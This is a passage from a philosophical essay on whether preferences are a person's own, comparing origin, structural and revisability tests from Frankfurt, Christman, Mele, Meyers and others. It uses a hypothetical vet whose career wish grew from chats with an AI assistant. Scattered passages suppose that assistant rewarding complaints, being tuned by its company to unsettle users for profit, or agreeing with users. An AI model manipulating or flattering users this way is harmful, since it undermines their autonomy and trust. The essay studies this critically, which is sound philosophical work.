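# Judging Preferences by Whether They Can Still Be Revised: Autonomy Without an Origin Test, and What It Implies for AI Influence

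## What makes a preference a person's own, and why its origin may not settle it

Personal autonomy means governing one's own life. Philosophers disagree about what it requires, but most of their proposed conditions fall into two families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls competency conditions and authenticity conditions. Competency conditions concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control, while authenticity conditions concern whether the preferences a person acts on are truly hers. "Preference" here means any desire, value or commitment that moves someone to choose, which some authors call a "pro-attitude".

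Authenticity differs from freedom of action. Hypnosis and subliminal messages work by making a person want something and, as Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History*, they do not stop her from doing what she wants. She can therefore have a complaint even if nobody obstructs her.

Suppose a veterinary surgeon, Ruth, has loved her work for fifteen years. She starts using an AI assistant to write up case notes, and soon she is also telling it about the owners who cannot pay, the animals she has to put down, and the business partner who gives her every holiday shift. The assistant replies patiently, brings up things she mentioned weeks ago, and describes other careers open to someone with her training. After seven months she wants to leave the profession. Nobody has threatened her or, as far as she knows, lied to her, and when friends ask why she wants to leave, she can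 give reasons. Is this wish her own?

The case leaves out several facts, and philosophers disagree about which of them matter. The assistant may have given Ruth figures on pay and injuries, which she checked and weighed, or it may only have responded more warmly whenever she complained, so that she complained more. She may be able to reconsider next month, or she may have lost the habit of questioning what she wants.

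### Three kinds of test

Under a structural test, whether a preference is a person's own depends on how it fits her other attitudes now, and under an origin test, on how she came to have it. Under a forward-looking test, it depends on whether she remains disposed and able to question the preference, judge it soundly, and change or drop it if she judges that best. This disposition and ability is the preference's revisability.

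The best-known structural test comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have some first-order desire. Frankfurt is most concerned with second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves her to act.

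Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and wants that desire to win. When the craving wins anyway, he can intelligibly say that the force moving him is not his own. The addict Frankfurt calls a wanton may feel the same conflict but has no preference about which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it faded. The craving would move him whatever he thought of it, but Frankfurt holds that because he wants it to move him, he has made this will his own and takes the drug freely.

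Ruth passes Frankfurt's test if, on reflection, she wants to be guided by her wish to leave. The test does not depend on where the wish came from or whether she could get rid of it. The willing addict could not get rid of his craving, so he would fail a test of revisability even though he passes Frankfurt's.

Hardly any philosophers hold a purely forward-looking view, but several have included the idea in broader accounts. Diana Meyers ties authenticity to the skills people use to discover and direct themselves. Alfred Mele once proposed a condition concerning whether a person can give up a desire, and Christman later adopted a test based on how a person would respond to sustained reflection on a preference and its history. They developed these proposals during a debate over whether the structure of a person's desires is enough to make a desire the person's own.

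### Psychological twins and the turn to history

Structural tests have a problem because someone could tamper with the structure they examine. In the simplest version, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, a hypnotist interferes with a person's second-order desires so that she endorses whatever the hypnotist wants her to want. She then satisfies Frankfurt's test because of the interference.

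Mele's story of two philosophers, retold in Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, makes the point harder to evade. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values, erasing whatever competes with it. Beth is now Ann's psychological twin in the relevant respect, so she meets any structural condition that Ann meets.

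Most people want to say that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and Beth's is not. If their minds are now alike, the difference must lie elsewhere, most obviously in their pasts. Weimer (2009) accepts this reasoning in *Beyond History*, arguing that a victim of mind control need not differ internally in any relevant way from someone shaped by ordinary causes, so a theory that distinguishes between them must appeal to their histories.

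Frankfurt rejects the first step. In a 2002 passage that Cyr (2018) quotes in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, he accepts that a manipulator may give someone a whole new character, and holds that that person is then morally responsible for the conduct it leads to. On this view, circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and it does not matter whether they include another person's designs. The position is consistent, but it is hard to accept after reading about the dean. A forward-looking test faces some of the same difficulty, since two people with identical minds also have identical powers to reconsider.

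Philosophers who turned to history had to decide what to look for in it. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, builds the answer into a definition, on which authentic values have a causal history free of coercion and manipulation. Christman's 1991 proposal leaves more to the person herself. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out its three conditions, which come to this:

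1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended.
2. Her lack of resistance did not depend, or would not have depended, on factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. The reflection in question is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman's requirement of minimal rationality is modest and mainly rules out manifest inconsistency. He doesn't list forbidden causes because, he argues, for any process said to destroy autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. In Ruth's case, the question is whether, thinking clearly, she would have objected if she had watched her wish to leave develop over those seven months.

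In the version of Mele's own origin condition that Weimer quotes, a person is compelled to have a preference, and so does not have it authentically, if it bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, she is practically unable to shed it as a result, and certain other conditions hold. These capacities include assessing and revising her values rationally, and identifying with values after informed, critical reflection. Because the condition includes whether she can shed the preference, it already concerns more than origin. Similar accounts are common in the debate on moral responsibility, where *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* groups them as "bypassing views".

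If the assistant gave Ruth figures that she weighed, it influenced her through those capacities, but if its tone shifted her mood a little each evening without her noticing, it bypassed them. Seven months of conversation could easily include plenty of both kinds of influence.

### The case against origin tests

Nobody chooses their first values. Cyr makes this point through a regress argument about free will. If acting freely requires having earlier controlled what one would be like, then exercising that control freely requires still earlier control, and so on without end. No one could meet this requirement, because people have a beginning. By the same reasoning, if a preference were a person's own only when they had controlled all of its sources, no preference would belong to anyone.

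That result is unacceptable on most understandings of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous, setting aside those with debilitating pathologies or under oppressive conditions. A life without outside influence would not be an improvement either. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, observes that if culture, family and friends had not shaped our values, we might have none.

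Christman and Mele can agree with all of this. Christman starts his 1991 article by admitting that no one is self-made. In his 2025 article *Moral Responsibility*, Mele defends only a negative historical requirement, under which a person must lack a certain kind of past but need not have created herself. The regress therefore rules out a strict origin test but not the moderate ones.

Cyr tries to extend the argument to moderate historical requirements. People can be morally responsible for what they do, Cyr argues, even when their whole character is a matter of luck, as it must be at the start of anyone's moral life. Cyr sees no relevant difference between such people and someone manipulated as Beth was, and concludes that Beth can be responsible too and that historical requirements are false. History can still affect the degree of responsibility on this view, so Beth is less responsible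 for staying late than Ann would be. The argument concerns responsibility, and it applies to authenticity only if owning a preference works in a similar way.

The second premise is the weak point. A child acquiring first values has little to lose, whereas Beth had a settled outlook of her own making, which the brainwashers destroyed. Mele extends this point even to children by imagining Mickey, a kind boy just short of the age of moral responsibility, who receives a little rascal's values overnight and does something nasty the next morning. The philosopher Michael McKenna thinks it is "just dumb luck" which values a child starts with. Mele replies that blaming Mickey would still be unfair, partly because the boy had already begun, in a small way, to learn from his actions and adjust.

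On this point Ruth is more like Beth than like a newborn, because she had a vocation and lost it. Appealing to the luck of childhood does not show that losing it in this way was harmless. But Ruth changed slowly and kept thinking throughout, whereas the brainwashers changed Beth in one night without her thinking it through.

A dilemma that Callard (2018) adapts from Galen Strawson in *The Problem of Self-Creation* casts doubt on whether Ruth's earlier self could settle the matter by approving or rejecting the change. If a person's new values are continuous with her old ones, she is only working out what she already was. If they contradict the old ones or are unrelated to them, she has changed, but she did not bring about the change herself. Ruth's values have changed little if she concluded that her love of animals was a reason to leave a practice that treated them badly. If she simply stopped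 caring about the work, her old values could hardly have authorised the change. Callard responds that the link between old and new values can be teleological, with the values a person is reaching for helping to explain the change. A test that considers only what came before the new preference will have trouble accounting for this.

Ordinary upbringing raises a further problem, because much of it also bypasses reflection. Parents praise, scold, repeat themselves and set an example long before a child can assess any of it. Daniel Dennett discussed this problem in *Freedom Evolves* (2003), as quoted on the website The Information Philosopher. He had suggested that people are excused when foresighted agents manipulate them for the agents' own ends. But educators also design their dealings with children to further their own ends, above all to produce reliable moral agents, so Dennett asked what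 separates good education from propaganda and brainwashing.

A defender of the bypassing idea might answer that a small child has no capacities to bypass. On that view, parents' influence is acceptable, but so is implanting cruelty in a newborn. A better answer is that decent upbringing, whatever route it takes, leaves the child able to examine later what she has absorbed. Many people find this convincing, but it separates good influence from bad by whether she can revise her preferences rather than by where they came from.

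Reflective people know in a general way that parents, schooling and opportunity shaped them, but Cyr notes that they cannot determine the exact origins of the motives behind particular actions. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* raises a related worry about political theory, which is that legitimate institutions seem to require more self-knowledge and self-endorsement than most citizens reach. A test may be correct even when people cannot apply it. But this ignorance does mean that Ruth cannot wait for a full causal history before deciding whether to trust what she wants.

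The hypothetical half of Christman's 1991 test does not establish that Ruth's preference is her own. It depends on how she would have reacted had she attended to the process that formed the preference, and Christman concedes in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993) that any number of irrelevant and accidental factors could affect the answer. Ruth might have objected on a Monday after a bad shift but not minded that Thursday.

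Pervasive AI influence would make all this worse. Unlike a child looking back at her parents, Ruth can reread the conversations, but she can't learn from them which words moved her or why the system produced them. She could ask what she would have wanted without the assistant, but other AI systems may have influenced her too. Her sister may have used an assistant to draft the messages urging her to quit. An AI system may have written the article on burnout that she found so persuasive, and another may have drawn up the rota she hates. No version of her recent life is free of such influence and otherwise the same, so she has nothing to compare the present with.

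The assistant may not have a distinct share of the influence on Ruth. Shares make sense when causes add up, as when two people fill a bucket. If the assistant's remark moved Ruth only because her partner had cancelled her leave that morning, and the cancelled leave alone would have changed nothing, there is no good way to divide the effect between them. An experiment with a control group can measure how far an assistant shifts people on average, but not what it did to Ruth.

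These arguments count against making origin the whole test, particularly when a preference has a long and mixed history, as most do. They don't prove that origins are irrelevant. Beth's case still suggests that origins matter, and a documented act of brainwashing is strong evidence that something has gone wrong.

### Whose preference it is, and whether the influence was permissible

Christman mentions a problem for his own theory that points to a second question, whether the person who shaped a trait acted wrongly. Someone might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods her teacher used, so she judges the trait and its origin differently. If the methods were cruel, the teacher did wrong, and that would stay true no matter how thoroughly the adult pianist had made the music her own.

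Whether a preference is authentic is a question about the person who has it, and is separate from whether someone else acted permissibly in producing it. Origin tests tend to conflate the two questions, because the brainwashing that makes us doubt that Beth's devotion to philosophy is authentic also makes us angry with the dean. But inauthenticity and wrongdoing can each occur without the other. For example, a brain tumour might replace a person's values overnight, and she could reasonably disown the new ones although nobody had wronged her.

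Frankfurt thinks a desire's origin is irrelevant to whether it is a person's own, but he says explicitly that this excuses no one. If someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict, the two may both be fully responsible for his taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible. Frankfurt compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick separate switches at the same moment, either of which would have turned on the light. Responsibility for turning on the light is not split in half between them.

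So Ruth may examine her wish to leave, find that she could give it up, and keep it. There would then be good reason to call it hers. If she later learned that the company behind the assistant had tuned it to unsettle people in her line of work because the company sold retraining courses, she could still want to leave and be right to object to the tuning.

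## Meyers's view: authenticity through the skills of self-direction

Diana Meyers's account of autonomy grew out of a problem she met in a seminar on liberal feminism. If women's stated desires result from their inferior position, satisfying them means going along with injustice, but dismissing them disrespects the women. As Charles (2006) recounts in *The Limits of 'Autonomy' for Feminist Theory*, Meyers decided she needed to understand why some desires deserve to be taken more seriously than others. She worked out her answer in a 1987 article on feminine socialisation and a 1989 book, *Self, Society, and Personal Choice*.

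In *Personale Autonomie ohne Transzendenz*, a revised German version of material from the book, Meyers (2013) thinks that people need some control over their socialisation and gain it by what they do with the selves they already have. She objects to the idea that authentic desires are those of a core self that upbringing never touched, because she doubts that anyone could shed social influence so completely. Even someone who did would have no control over what that core was like, and people born with unfortunate dispositions would be stuck with them.

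### Discovering, defining and directing oneself

In the 1987 article, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes, Meyers contrasts doing what one wants with doing what one really wants. People find out what they really want, and come to live by it, through three connected activities. They learn what they feel, need and value (self-discovery), decide what sort of person to be (self-definition), and act accordingly (self-direction). Meyers calls the coordinated set of skills that these activities require "autonomy competency".

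The activities affect one another because what people do changes what they are like. Charles reports Meyers's example of James, who takes on so many projects that he is becoming superficial. He did not choose this tendency in advance, but if he notices it and dislikes it, he can cut his schedule and give a few projects more attention.

The authentic self is what emerges from this process. Meyers calls it an "evolving collocation of attributes", an arrangement of traits, values and aims that keeps changing as the person reflects, deliberates and acts. If what a person really wants is whatever her skills produce, it is hard to see how she could be mistaken about it. Yet Meyers requires autonomous people to be able to correct such mistakes. Her examples suggest that the mistakes show up over time, in boredom, lasting regret, or traits that a person dislikes in herself.

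Unhappiness with one's circumstances is weaker evidence. Meyers imagines two painters, Maxine and Henri, whose first exhibition is ridiculed by critics. Henri is delighted, while Maxine feels humiliated but cannot abandon her style without giving up her artistic integrity. Maxine is autonomous despite her unhappiness. Likewise, Ruth's misery at the veterinary practice does not by itself show that the work was never really hers.

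Two more characters show what the skills do. Martin's father is a doctor, and his parents have groomed him for medicine all his life and taught him to feel deeply guilty when he disappoints them. At college he avoids effort in anything outside science. He finds medical school gruelling and often pointless, but it never occurs to him to explore these feelings or reconsider his career. At forty he is a respected and wealthy surgeon.

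Sharon's father coaches tennis and hopes to pass on his love of sport. She wins a sports scholarship, but at college she tries courses in many fields and asks herself each term which suit her. She comes to dislike the rivalry among her teammates. She weighs the money she might earn against her other interests, takes advice on other ways to pay for her studies, and leaves the team to become a physiotherapist. When her coaches try to tempt her back, she turns them down without reconsidering.

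Both have careers that reflect their fathers' influence, but Meyers counts only Sharon's choice as autonomous because of how each responded to that influence. Sharon's quick refusals also count as autonomous, because they follow from a decision she made carefully and she would still notice if she became bored or dissatisfied.

### The seven groups of skills

In Part 2.4 of her 1989 book, Meyers criticises the political philosopher John Rawls for recommending rational deliberation about one's life without explaining how anyone achieves it. Autonomy competency is meant to fill this gap and to explain how fallible people recognise and correct their mistakes. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), she sorts the skills involved into seven groups. Ruth would need all of them to review her wish to leave veterinary work.

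Ruth would first need skills of introspection. These make people sensitive to their feelings and desires, and help them interpret what they find and judge how accurate the interpretation is. Ruth knows that she dreads going to work. If she pays attention, she may find that the dread is worst when her business partner is in and disappears when Ruth is out on farm visits. She may also come to doubt that "burnout" is the right word, though she has used it about herself ever since she picked it up from an article.

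Communication skills let a person draw on what others have seen and know, and on their advice and support. They matter for revision because someone can misread herself in the same way for years. A nurse who has worked beside Ruth for a decade may recall that Ruth made the same complaints long before she had an assistant. The assistant cannot tell her this, since it knows her working life only from her own descriptions. Keller's *Autonomy, Relationality, and Feminist Ethics* (1997) uses Meyers's account as the basis for a model of autonomy centred on dialogue.

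Ruth also has to weigh a wish that is a few months old against fifteen years of experience. Memory skills let people recall relevant episodes from their own lives, the lives of acquaintances, and even literature. If Ruth has spent her evenings describing the worst part of each day, those parts will come to mind most easily. She may have to work to remember the winter six years ago when she also wanted to quit, and what made her stay.

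Doubting a preference achieves little if no alternative comes to mind. Imagination skills let people picture feasible options and try out different ideas of who they might become. The assistant has helped Ruth do this by describing other careers, but she may have to think of some options herself, such as buying out her partner or working three days a week.

Analytical and reasoning skills let Ruth compare these options. She has been treating her troubles as one problem, but they have different remedies. A new partner would deal with the holiday shifts, and a hardship fund might help some of the owners who cannot pay. To stop putting animals down, though, she would have to leave, or at least give up clinical work. If that weighs on her most, her wish to leave has a better basis than she realised.

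Either conclusion could be painful. Ruth may have to admit that she spent months planning her life around a bad mood, or give up the idea that she was born to be a vet. Self-nurturing skills help people cope with such setbacks and trust that they can carry on. Someone without these skills might see a good reason to change and be unable to face it.

Finally, she has to act. Volitional skills enable people to resist pressure to conform and to stay committed to their own values and goals. Ruth would need these skills whether she quit while clients begged her to stay or kept her job while her sister urged her to go. A person who never changes her mind may therefore be using the whole competency, provided she keeps her preferences because she has examined them.

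An earlier list, which Charles quotes from Meyers's 2002 book *Gender in the Mirror*, includes an eighth group, interpersonal skills for joining with others to change institutions. These skills are useful because some preferences respond to conditions that one person cannot change. Ruth might want to stay if the vets in her district shared holiday cover, which she could not arrange alone.

The list of skills makes revisability much more specific than the claim that Ruth could change her mind. It identifies different places where revision can fail. For example, a person might reason superbly about her career but never notice that it bores her. The list is less helpful about how much of each skill is enough.

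Charles raises the deeper difficulty that people cannot critically reflect on desires that remain unconscious and unarticulated. If the assistant's tone gradually lowered Ruth's mood, she may notice the dread but not what produced it. Meyers can accept much of this, because Ruth's skills have to help her assess the wish, and she can do that without tracing its causes. But if the same influence also shaped which memories and arguments seem important to her, her assessment will be less reliable than it feels.

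### Why autonomy comes in degrees

People can be better or worse at any competency. Charles compares someone who can cook a plain, nourishing dinner for his family with the chef of a four-star restaurant. For Meyers, a minimally autonomous person has some disposition to consult herself and act on her own beliefs, while a fully autonomous person has a complete set of well-developed, well-coordinated skills. Medial autonomy is the wide range in between, and Meyers sets no sharp boundaries between the levels.

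Autonomy also varies between parts of a life. It is episodic when a person asks what she really wants to do in a particular situation and does it, and programmatic when she asks how she really wants to live. Her answer to the second question is a life plan, which Meyers thinks can be quite sketchy. The plan may centre on a career, a value or an attachment to another person, and nearly everyone has one.

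Martin may make excellent decisions of his own in the operating theatre even though he never properly chose to become a surgeon. Meyers speaks of "pockets" of autonomy in particular actions and "threads" of autonomy in particular areas of life. One of her examples is an artist who is clinically insane and has little control over his daily affairs, but whose art expresses his own decisions.

Even many such pockets do not add up to programmatic autonomy. A person can be content with each decision as she makes it and still reject the overall pattern once she sees it. This could easily happen to Ruth. She may decide thoughtfully how to treat each animal and, on each of two hundred evenings, whether she feels like talking to the assistant, without ever asking where the conversations were leading.

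Meyers argues that control over a whole life requires an integrated personality. An integrated person's traits can combine in many ways and show in different settings, without permanent conflict or rigid separation. She contrasts this with Jennifer, a lawyer who is ruthless with colleagues and gentle with her family, and does not realize how much the two differ. In each setting Jennifer cannot clearly picture the other, so she cannot compare what she wants in each. Ruth might be in a similar state if she were brisk and absorbed at the practice, despaired every evening on her phone, and never compared the two.

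The same upbringing can strengthen one part of the competency and damage another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Meyers thinks that Western girls learn an emotional receptiveness that helps them with self-discovery, but that their upbringing tends to hold back self-definition and self-direction. For boys, the pattern tends to be reversed. Charles connects this pattern with particular skills, arguing that low self-confidence weakens self-nurturing and the will to resist convention, whereas difficulty in talking about feelings weakens introspection and communication. Meyers relied on research from the 1980s and earlier, so her generalisations about girls and boys may fit today's children less well, though the broader point about upbringing is more durable.

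All this makes autonomy hard to measure from outside. Meyers admits in her chapter for Veltman and Piper that gauging someone's overall proficiency would be fanciful, if not comical, when a doctor or social worker has to decide quickly. She recommends a simpler test for those settings, based on the work of Andrea Westlund, who holds that autonomous people are ready to answer legitimate challenges to their commitments. Meyers doubts that autonomy always requires this, but she is inclined to accept sensible answers as enough reason not to override a person's decision. Ruth can already give her friends reasons for leaving, which is a strong argument against interfering with her, even if she has not yet looked very hard at her wish to leave.

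### Neutral about what people choose

The list does not settle whether Ruth should leave. Meyers intends this, because she wants a value-neutral theory, one that places no limits on the values people can autonomously live by. She nonetheless accepts that her seven groups of skills have values built into them, including rationality, self-esteem, resilience, tenacity and corrigibility (openness to correction).

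Paul Benson, another philosopher of autonomy, therefore describes her theory as "weakly substantive", a moderate position between neutrality and theories that prescribe particular values. Meyers replies that this conflates two separate ways a theory can involve values. It may restrict what people can autonomously choose, or it may use values to describe the process of choosing. Her own theory places no restrictions on what people can autonomously choose, but it openly uses values to describe the process, as she thinks nearly every credible theory must. Even rational choice theory, often considered a model of neutrality, assumes that it is good for a chooser to be consistent and to know the relevant facts.

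Meyers compares autonomy competency with the experimental method in science. Scientists who use it rely on accurate data and repeatable results, but the method does not determine which questions they ask or what they discover. Similarly, autonomous people do not have to endorse the values embedded in the skills. A child with a fortunate upbringing picks up the skills much as she learns to walk, and as an adult she might be surprised to hear that she exemplifies corrigibility.

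These qualities are not enough for autonomy, either. Meyers imagines someone who devotes all her creativity and tenacity to writing great novels, or to raising perfect children, by other people's standards. She may be admirable, but she is not autonomous if she never considers whether this life expresses her own needs and values.

The distinction is sound, but it makes the theory neutral only in a limited sense. Meyers rules out no choice, but she expects people who use the skills to make some choices less often. For example, a woman can decide autonomously, after careful thought, to join a religious order that forbids its members to question their vocation. If she then obeys the rule completely, she will stop using the skills, and as they weaken, her later years will become less autonomous than her decision to enter. Corrigibility therefore favors holding commitments in a way that leaves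 them open to question, without dictating what they are.

### Skilled people and oppressive norms

The main feminist objection is that this view is too permissive. Natalie Stoljar maintains that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous, even when a woman has reflected on and endorsed them. Benson's well-known example is an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her courses, has many friends and leads a full life, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body.

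Benson originally used the example of the student against Christman's historical test. The student has absorbed the norms so deeply that she might not have resisted them even if she had noticed herself acquiring them. The example is also a problem for Meyers's view. The student could be perceptive about her shame, discuss it with friends who share her standards, remember the compliments that followed a diet, imagine herself thinner, and reason carefully about which treatments to buy. She would be using many of the seven kinds of skill and might still accept the norm that links her worth to her looks.

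Meyers says that no capacity for autonomy offers failsafe protection. She thinks that people with well-developed skills of self-direction, who use them regularly and turn to them when they face major decisions or sense trouble, are less likely in the long run to submit to oppressive practices and more likely to join others in opposing them. This prediction is about tendencies, so it gives the student no guarantee, but it is plausible, since a person who keeps examining what she feels has more chances to notice that a norm is hurting her.

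In the rest of her reply, Meyers objects to Stoljar's alternative. If complying with an oppressive norm were enough to make a choice non-autonomous, observers could tell that a woman lacked autonomy just by looking at what she did. Meyers follows Serene Khader in rejecting this, since two women may behave identically for different reasons, and learning those reasons requires talking with them. Stoljar's own theory requires autonomous people to be able to judge choices by correct norms, which comes close to equating self-government with being right. Meyers adds that judging women's autonomy by their defiance puts too much of the work of fighting injustice on those who suffer it. Feminists have also changed their minds about which practices are objectionable, so a theory tied to their present views could count some autonomous people as non-autonomous and some non-autonomous people as autonomous.

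In *Feminism and Women's Autonomy*, Meyers (2000) applies this reasoning to a hard case, female genital cutting. She finds ample evidence that many women exercise effective agency over the practice, some by complying and others by resisting. Some women conclude that marriage, children or the cohesion of their culture matters more to them than bodily integrity. Meyers thinks nobody has good enough grounds to say that such women never decide autonomously.

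Yet Meyers also warns theorists who share her neutrality that even someone whose traits fit together and work well may need "rigorous scrutiny and drastic overhaul". This is a substantial concession, because she treats an integrated personality as the result of using autonomy competency well. She admits here that a settled, harmonious person can still have missed something important, so integration is poor evidence that the person has used those skills well. A woman whose upbringing fitted her perfectly to her role, for example, may feel less conflict than someone who has begun to question it.

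Susan Babbitt thinks autonomous people must live in ways that let them flourish. She argues that someone who feels no need to overhaul her harmful preferences may have to lose them through a conversion she does not control, and that she can gain autonomy as a result. Meyers objects that such a person might just as easily become a mindless follower of a cult leader. Unless Babbitt can say who can be trusted to convert people, the result depends on luck. The case would be different if the person had decided to give up control temporarily, as when a smoker chooses hypnosis to quit.

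Meyers prefers education programmes that exercise the skills of self-direction and leave the conclusion to the women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three of her examples. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality. Another asked them to empathise with women who had developed infections and with the families of women and girls who had died. A third asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. The organisers are not entirely neutral, because they choose what participants will think about. But a participant can disagree and reach a conclusion that the organisers dislike, and she gains practice in examining her life.

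This does not refute Stoljar. Khader (2020) observes that feminists do not share intuitions about these cases, such as the woman who reflectively endorses the belief that wives should be submissive. Meyers has the better case if the question is whether a preference is a person's own, since a theory that counts only good preferences as her own leaves little room for her to be wrong. The student's devotion to her appearance may be her own to a considerable degree and still be bad for her, and the fashion industry may have wronged her by encouraging it.

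### Having the skills and using them

Much of Meyers's account is forward-looking. She describes life plans as unfolding programmes that people constantly revise, and Sharon's automatic refusals count as autonomous only as long as she would notice a change in her inclinations. People with the competency do not have to examine every trait. Meyers thinks they are perceptive enough to catch serious faults and resourceful enough to correct them, so the traits they like or tacitly accept belong to their authentic selves, at least for now.

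But having the skills is not enough, because a person must also use them successfully. A spontaneous action gets its autonomy from a life plan that the person chose autonomously and still holds autonomously. Meyers also assumes that Sharon decided without undue pressure from her father or anyone else, so some facts about how a choice came about do matter. Finally, Meyers requires an integrated personality, which is a structural condition.

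Meyers therefore considers a preference's history, but mainly what the person has done with it. In *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, Walsh (2023) similarly recommends examining the conditions of a person's past, present and future choices to detect oppressive socialisation without banning any particular choice.

If Ruth has all seven kinds of skill but has never used them to examine her wish to leave, a purely forward-looking test already counts the wish as hers, because she could question it and drop it. Meyers's account gives that conclusion weaker support. Tacit acceptance is a reasonable basis for owning a trait that Ruth has lived with for years and had many chances to reject. But her wish to leave is new and would overturn the plan she has built her adult life around, so she would have to ask herself whether she really wants to leave.

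If she does so and keeps the wish, the fact that it began in her conversations with the assistant need not count against it. It is harder to accept that the same reasoning seems to apply to a preference someone implanted in her, provided that she kept her skills and used them.

Meyers also writes that people must exercise these skills often enough to keep them from atrophying. Relying on an AI assistant might make this harder, though that is an empirical question. If Ruth lets the assistant recall her past, propose her options and compare them for her, she may make a good decision this year but be less able to reconsider it in five years.

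## The power to review a preference and drop it

A person can choose something carefully and later lose the power to undo the choice. Mele argued against Christman's original test in 1993 with such a case, which Weimer retells. Alice, a specialist in addiction, decides after careful reflection to become addicted to heroin to experience certain effects directly. She deliberately develops desires for the drug that she cannot resist. Later she becomes convinced that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised. She judges, explicitly and rationally, that it would be best to start getting rid of the desire immediately, but the addiction is too strong.

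Alice's desire has about as good a history as a desire could have. She brought it about on purpose, without being deceived or pressured, and so did not resist its development. It therefore passes Christman's 1991 test, under which a desire that developed in the right way remains autonomous for as long as it exists. Mele objects that Alice is plainly not governing herself with respect to a desire she rationally wants to be rid of. Mele also reports that Christman, in correspondence, wanted the minimal rationality requirement to apply in the present as well as while the desire was developing. That change would not obviously help with Alice, because her present reasoning is sound.

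### Being able to stop and being able to think about stopping

Mele's own proposal concerns a person who has a desire throughout some period. As Weimer quotes it, she possesses the desire autonomously during that period only if one of these is true:

1. She is capable of shedding the desire during the period.
2. She is not capable of shedding it, but she does not rationally judge during the period that it would be best to shed it.

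Alice cannot shed her craving and does judge that it would be best to, so she fails.

Mele left this condition out of the fuller theory in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. The book's bypassing condition does not apply to Alice, since she used her own capacities for control to produce the craving. Weimer points out that Mele still treats Alice as coming to possess her desire non-autonomously, although his theory no longer supports that verdict. Mele could restore the old condition without contradicting the book, because it describes only one way a preference can fail to be autonomous.

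Weimer thinks the old condition is correct but incomplete, and invents another heroin addict to show what is missing. She is called Beth but shares only her name with the brainwashed philosopher in Mele's story. She has exceptional willpower and access to rehabilitation programmes, and would stop using heroin if she ever judged that best. But she has lost both the inclination and the ability to consider whether she should stop. When she is high, she attends to the pleasure, and the rest of the time she thinks only about the next fix. If she did try to reflect, she would either lose concentration or convince herself, against the evidence, that she had everything under control.

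Beth meets Mele's condition, but like Alice, she cannot revise her preference. To revise a preference, a person has to form a sound judgement about it and then act on that judgement. Alice can form such a judgement but cannot act on it, while Beth's only obstacle is forming one.

Mele's second clause is lenient in another way, because a person can meet it by never asking whether to give up the preference. Frankfurt's willing addict meets it because he sees no reason to give up his craving. Weimer's restatement is slightly stronger, since it requires that a person be able to shed the preference if she judges that best. The willing addict fails this version because he would still have the craving even if he changed his mind about it. The two versions are easy to confuse because Alice fails both and Beth passes both.

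### Deciding when to think again

Richard Arneson, a political philosopher, had already described roughly what Beth lacks. In a 1994 essay that Weimer quotes, he argues that an autonomous person must choose a plan of life through critical reflection and stay disposed to review it if disturbing or unanticipated evidence shows that she should. She does not have to keep reviewing it, and if all goes well, she may never meet such evidence.

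Weimer applies this idea to single preferences rather than whole lives, and specifies that the review must be rational, so Beth's excuses to herself do not count. Arneson's wording also suggests that people fail the requirement only if they intentionally destroy their own powers of reason. Weimer disagrees, because someone who loses those powers in a car accident is just as unable to review what she wants. Likewise, if Ruth could no longer reason clearly about her career, the cause would not matter to this requirement, whether it was the assistant, the holiday shifts or a run of bad nights.

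The two philosophers also disagree about who decides when a review is due. Arneson lets the person herself set how much counterevidence would make her reconsider, as long as she is ready to revisit that decision if surprising evidence casts doubt on it. Weimer tests this with a case in which Alice distrusts her own judgement while she is on heroin and decides to reconsider only if her husband asks her to. News that he has become an addict himself, or that he plans to divorce her and use her addiction in a custody battle, should make her rethink the arrangement. But she might instead learn that the experiment is unexpectedly dangerous, when her husband has not asked her to do anything.

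If this news gives her no reason to rethink the arrangement, she can ignore the danger and still count as autonomous, which is implausible. If it does give her a reason, the reason cannot be doubt about her husband, since a fact about heroin is not direct evidence about his competence or motives. The reason must be that a competent and caring husband would have seen the danger and asked her to think again. But anyone who believes this already believes that the danger is a reason to reconsider the heroin, and that conclusion does not depend on the arrangement with her husband. Weimer therefore drops the self-set trigger and asks whether the evidence calls for a review of the preference itself.

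The argument counts against the idea that a person can simply decide what is a good reason to reconsider, but it allows triggers for reconsidering as a practical policy. Mele describes a sprinter who, after pranks by spectators, has decided to ignore shouts at the starting line unless she sees something in her way. She governs herself better with this policy. But it is sensible only because of the pranks, and she would need to change it if race officials began shouting warnings from the trackside.

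Ruth might have a policy of this kind without noticing. She may assume that the assistant would point out her mistakes, and so have stopped looking for them herself. On Arneson's version, she would have reason to revisit that assumption if she learned that such systems tend to agree with their users. On Weimer's version, she would also have reason to reconsider leaving if her business partner announced that he was retiring, whether or not the assistant mentioned it.

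### The combined condition

Weimer joins the repaired version of Arneson's idea to Mele's. A person's preference is autonomous only if she meets both of these requirements:

1. She is disposed and able to give it a rational, critical review when disturbing or unexpected evidence shows that it needs one.
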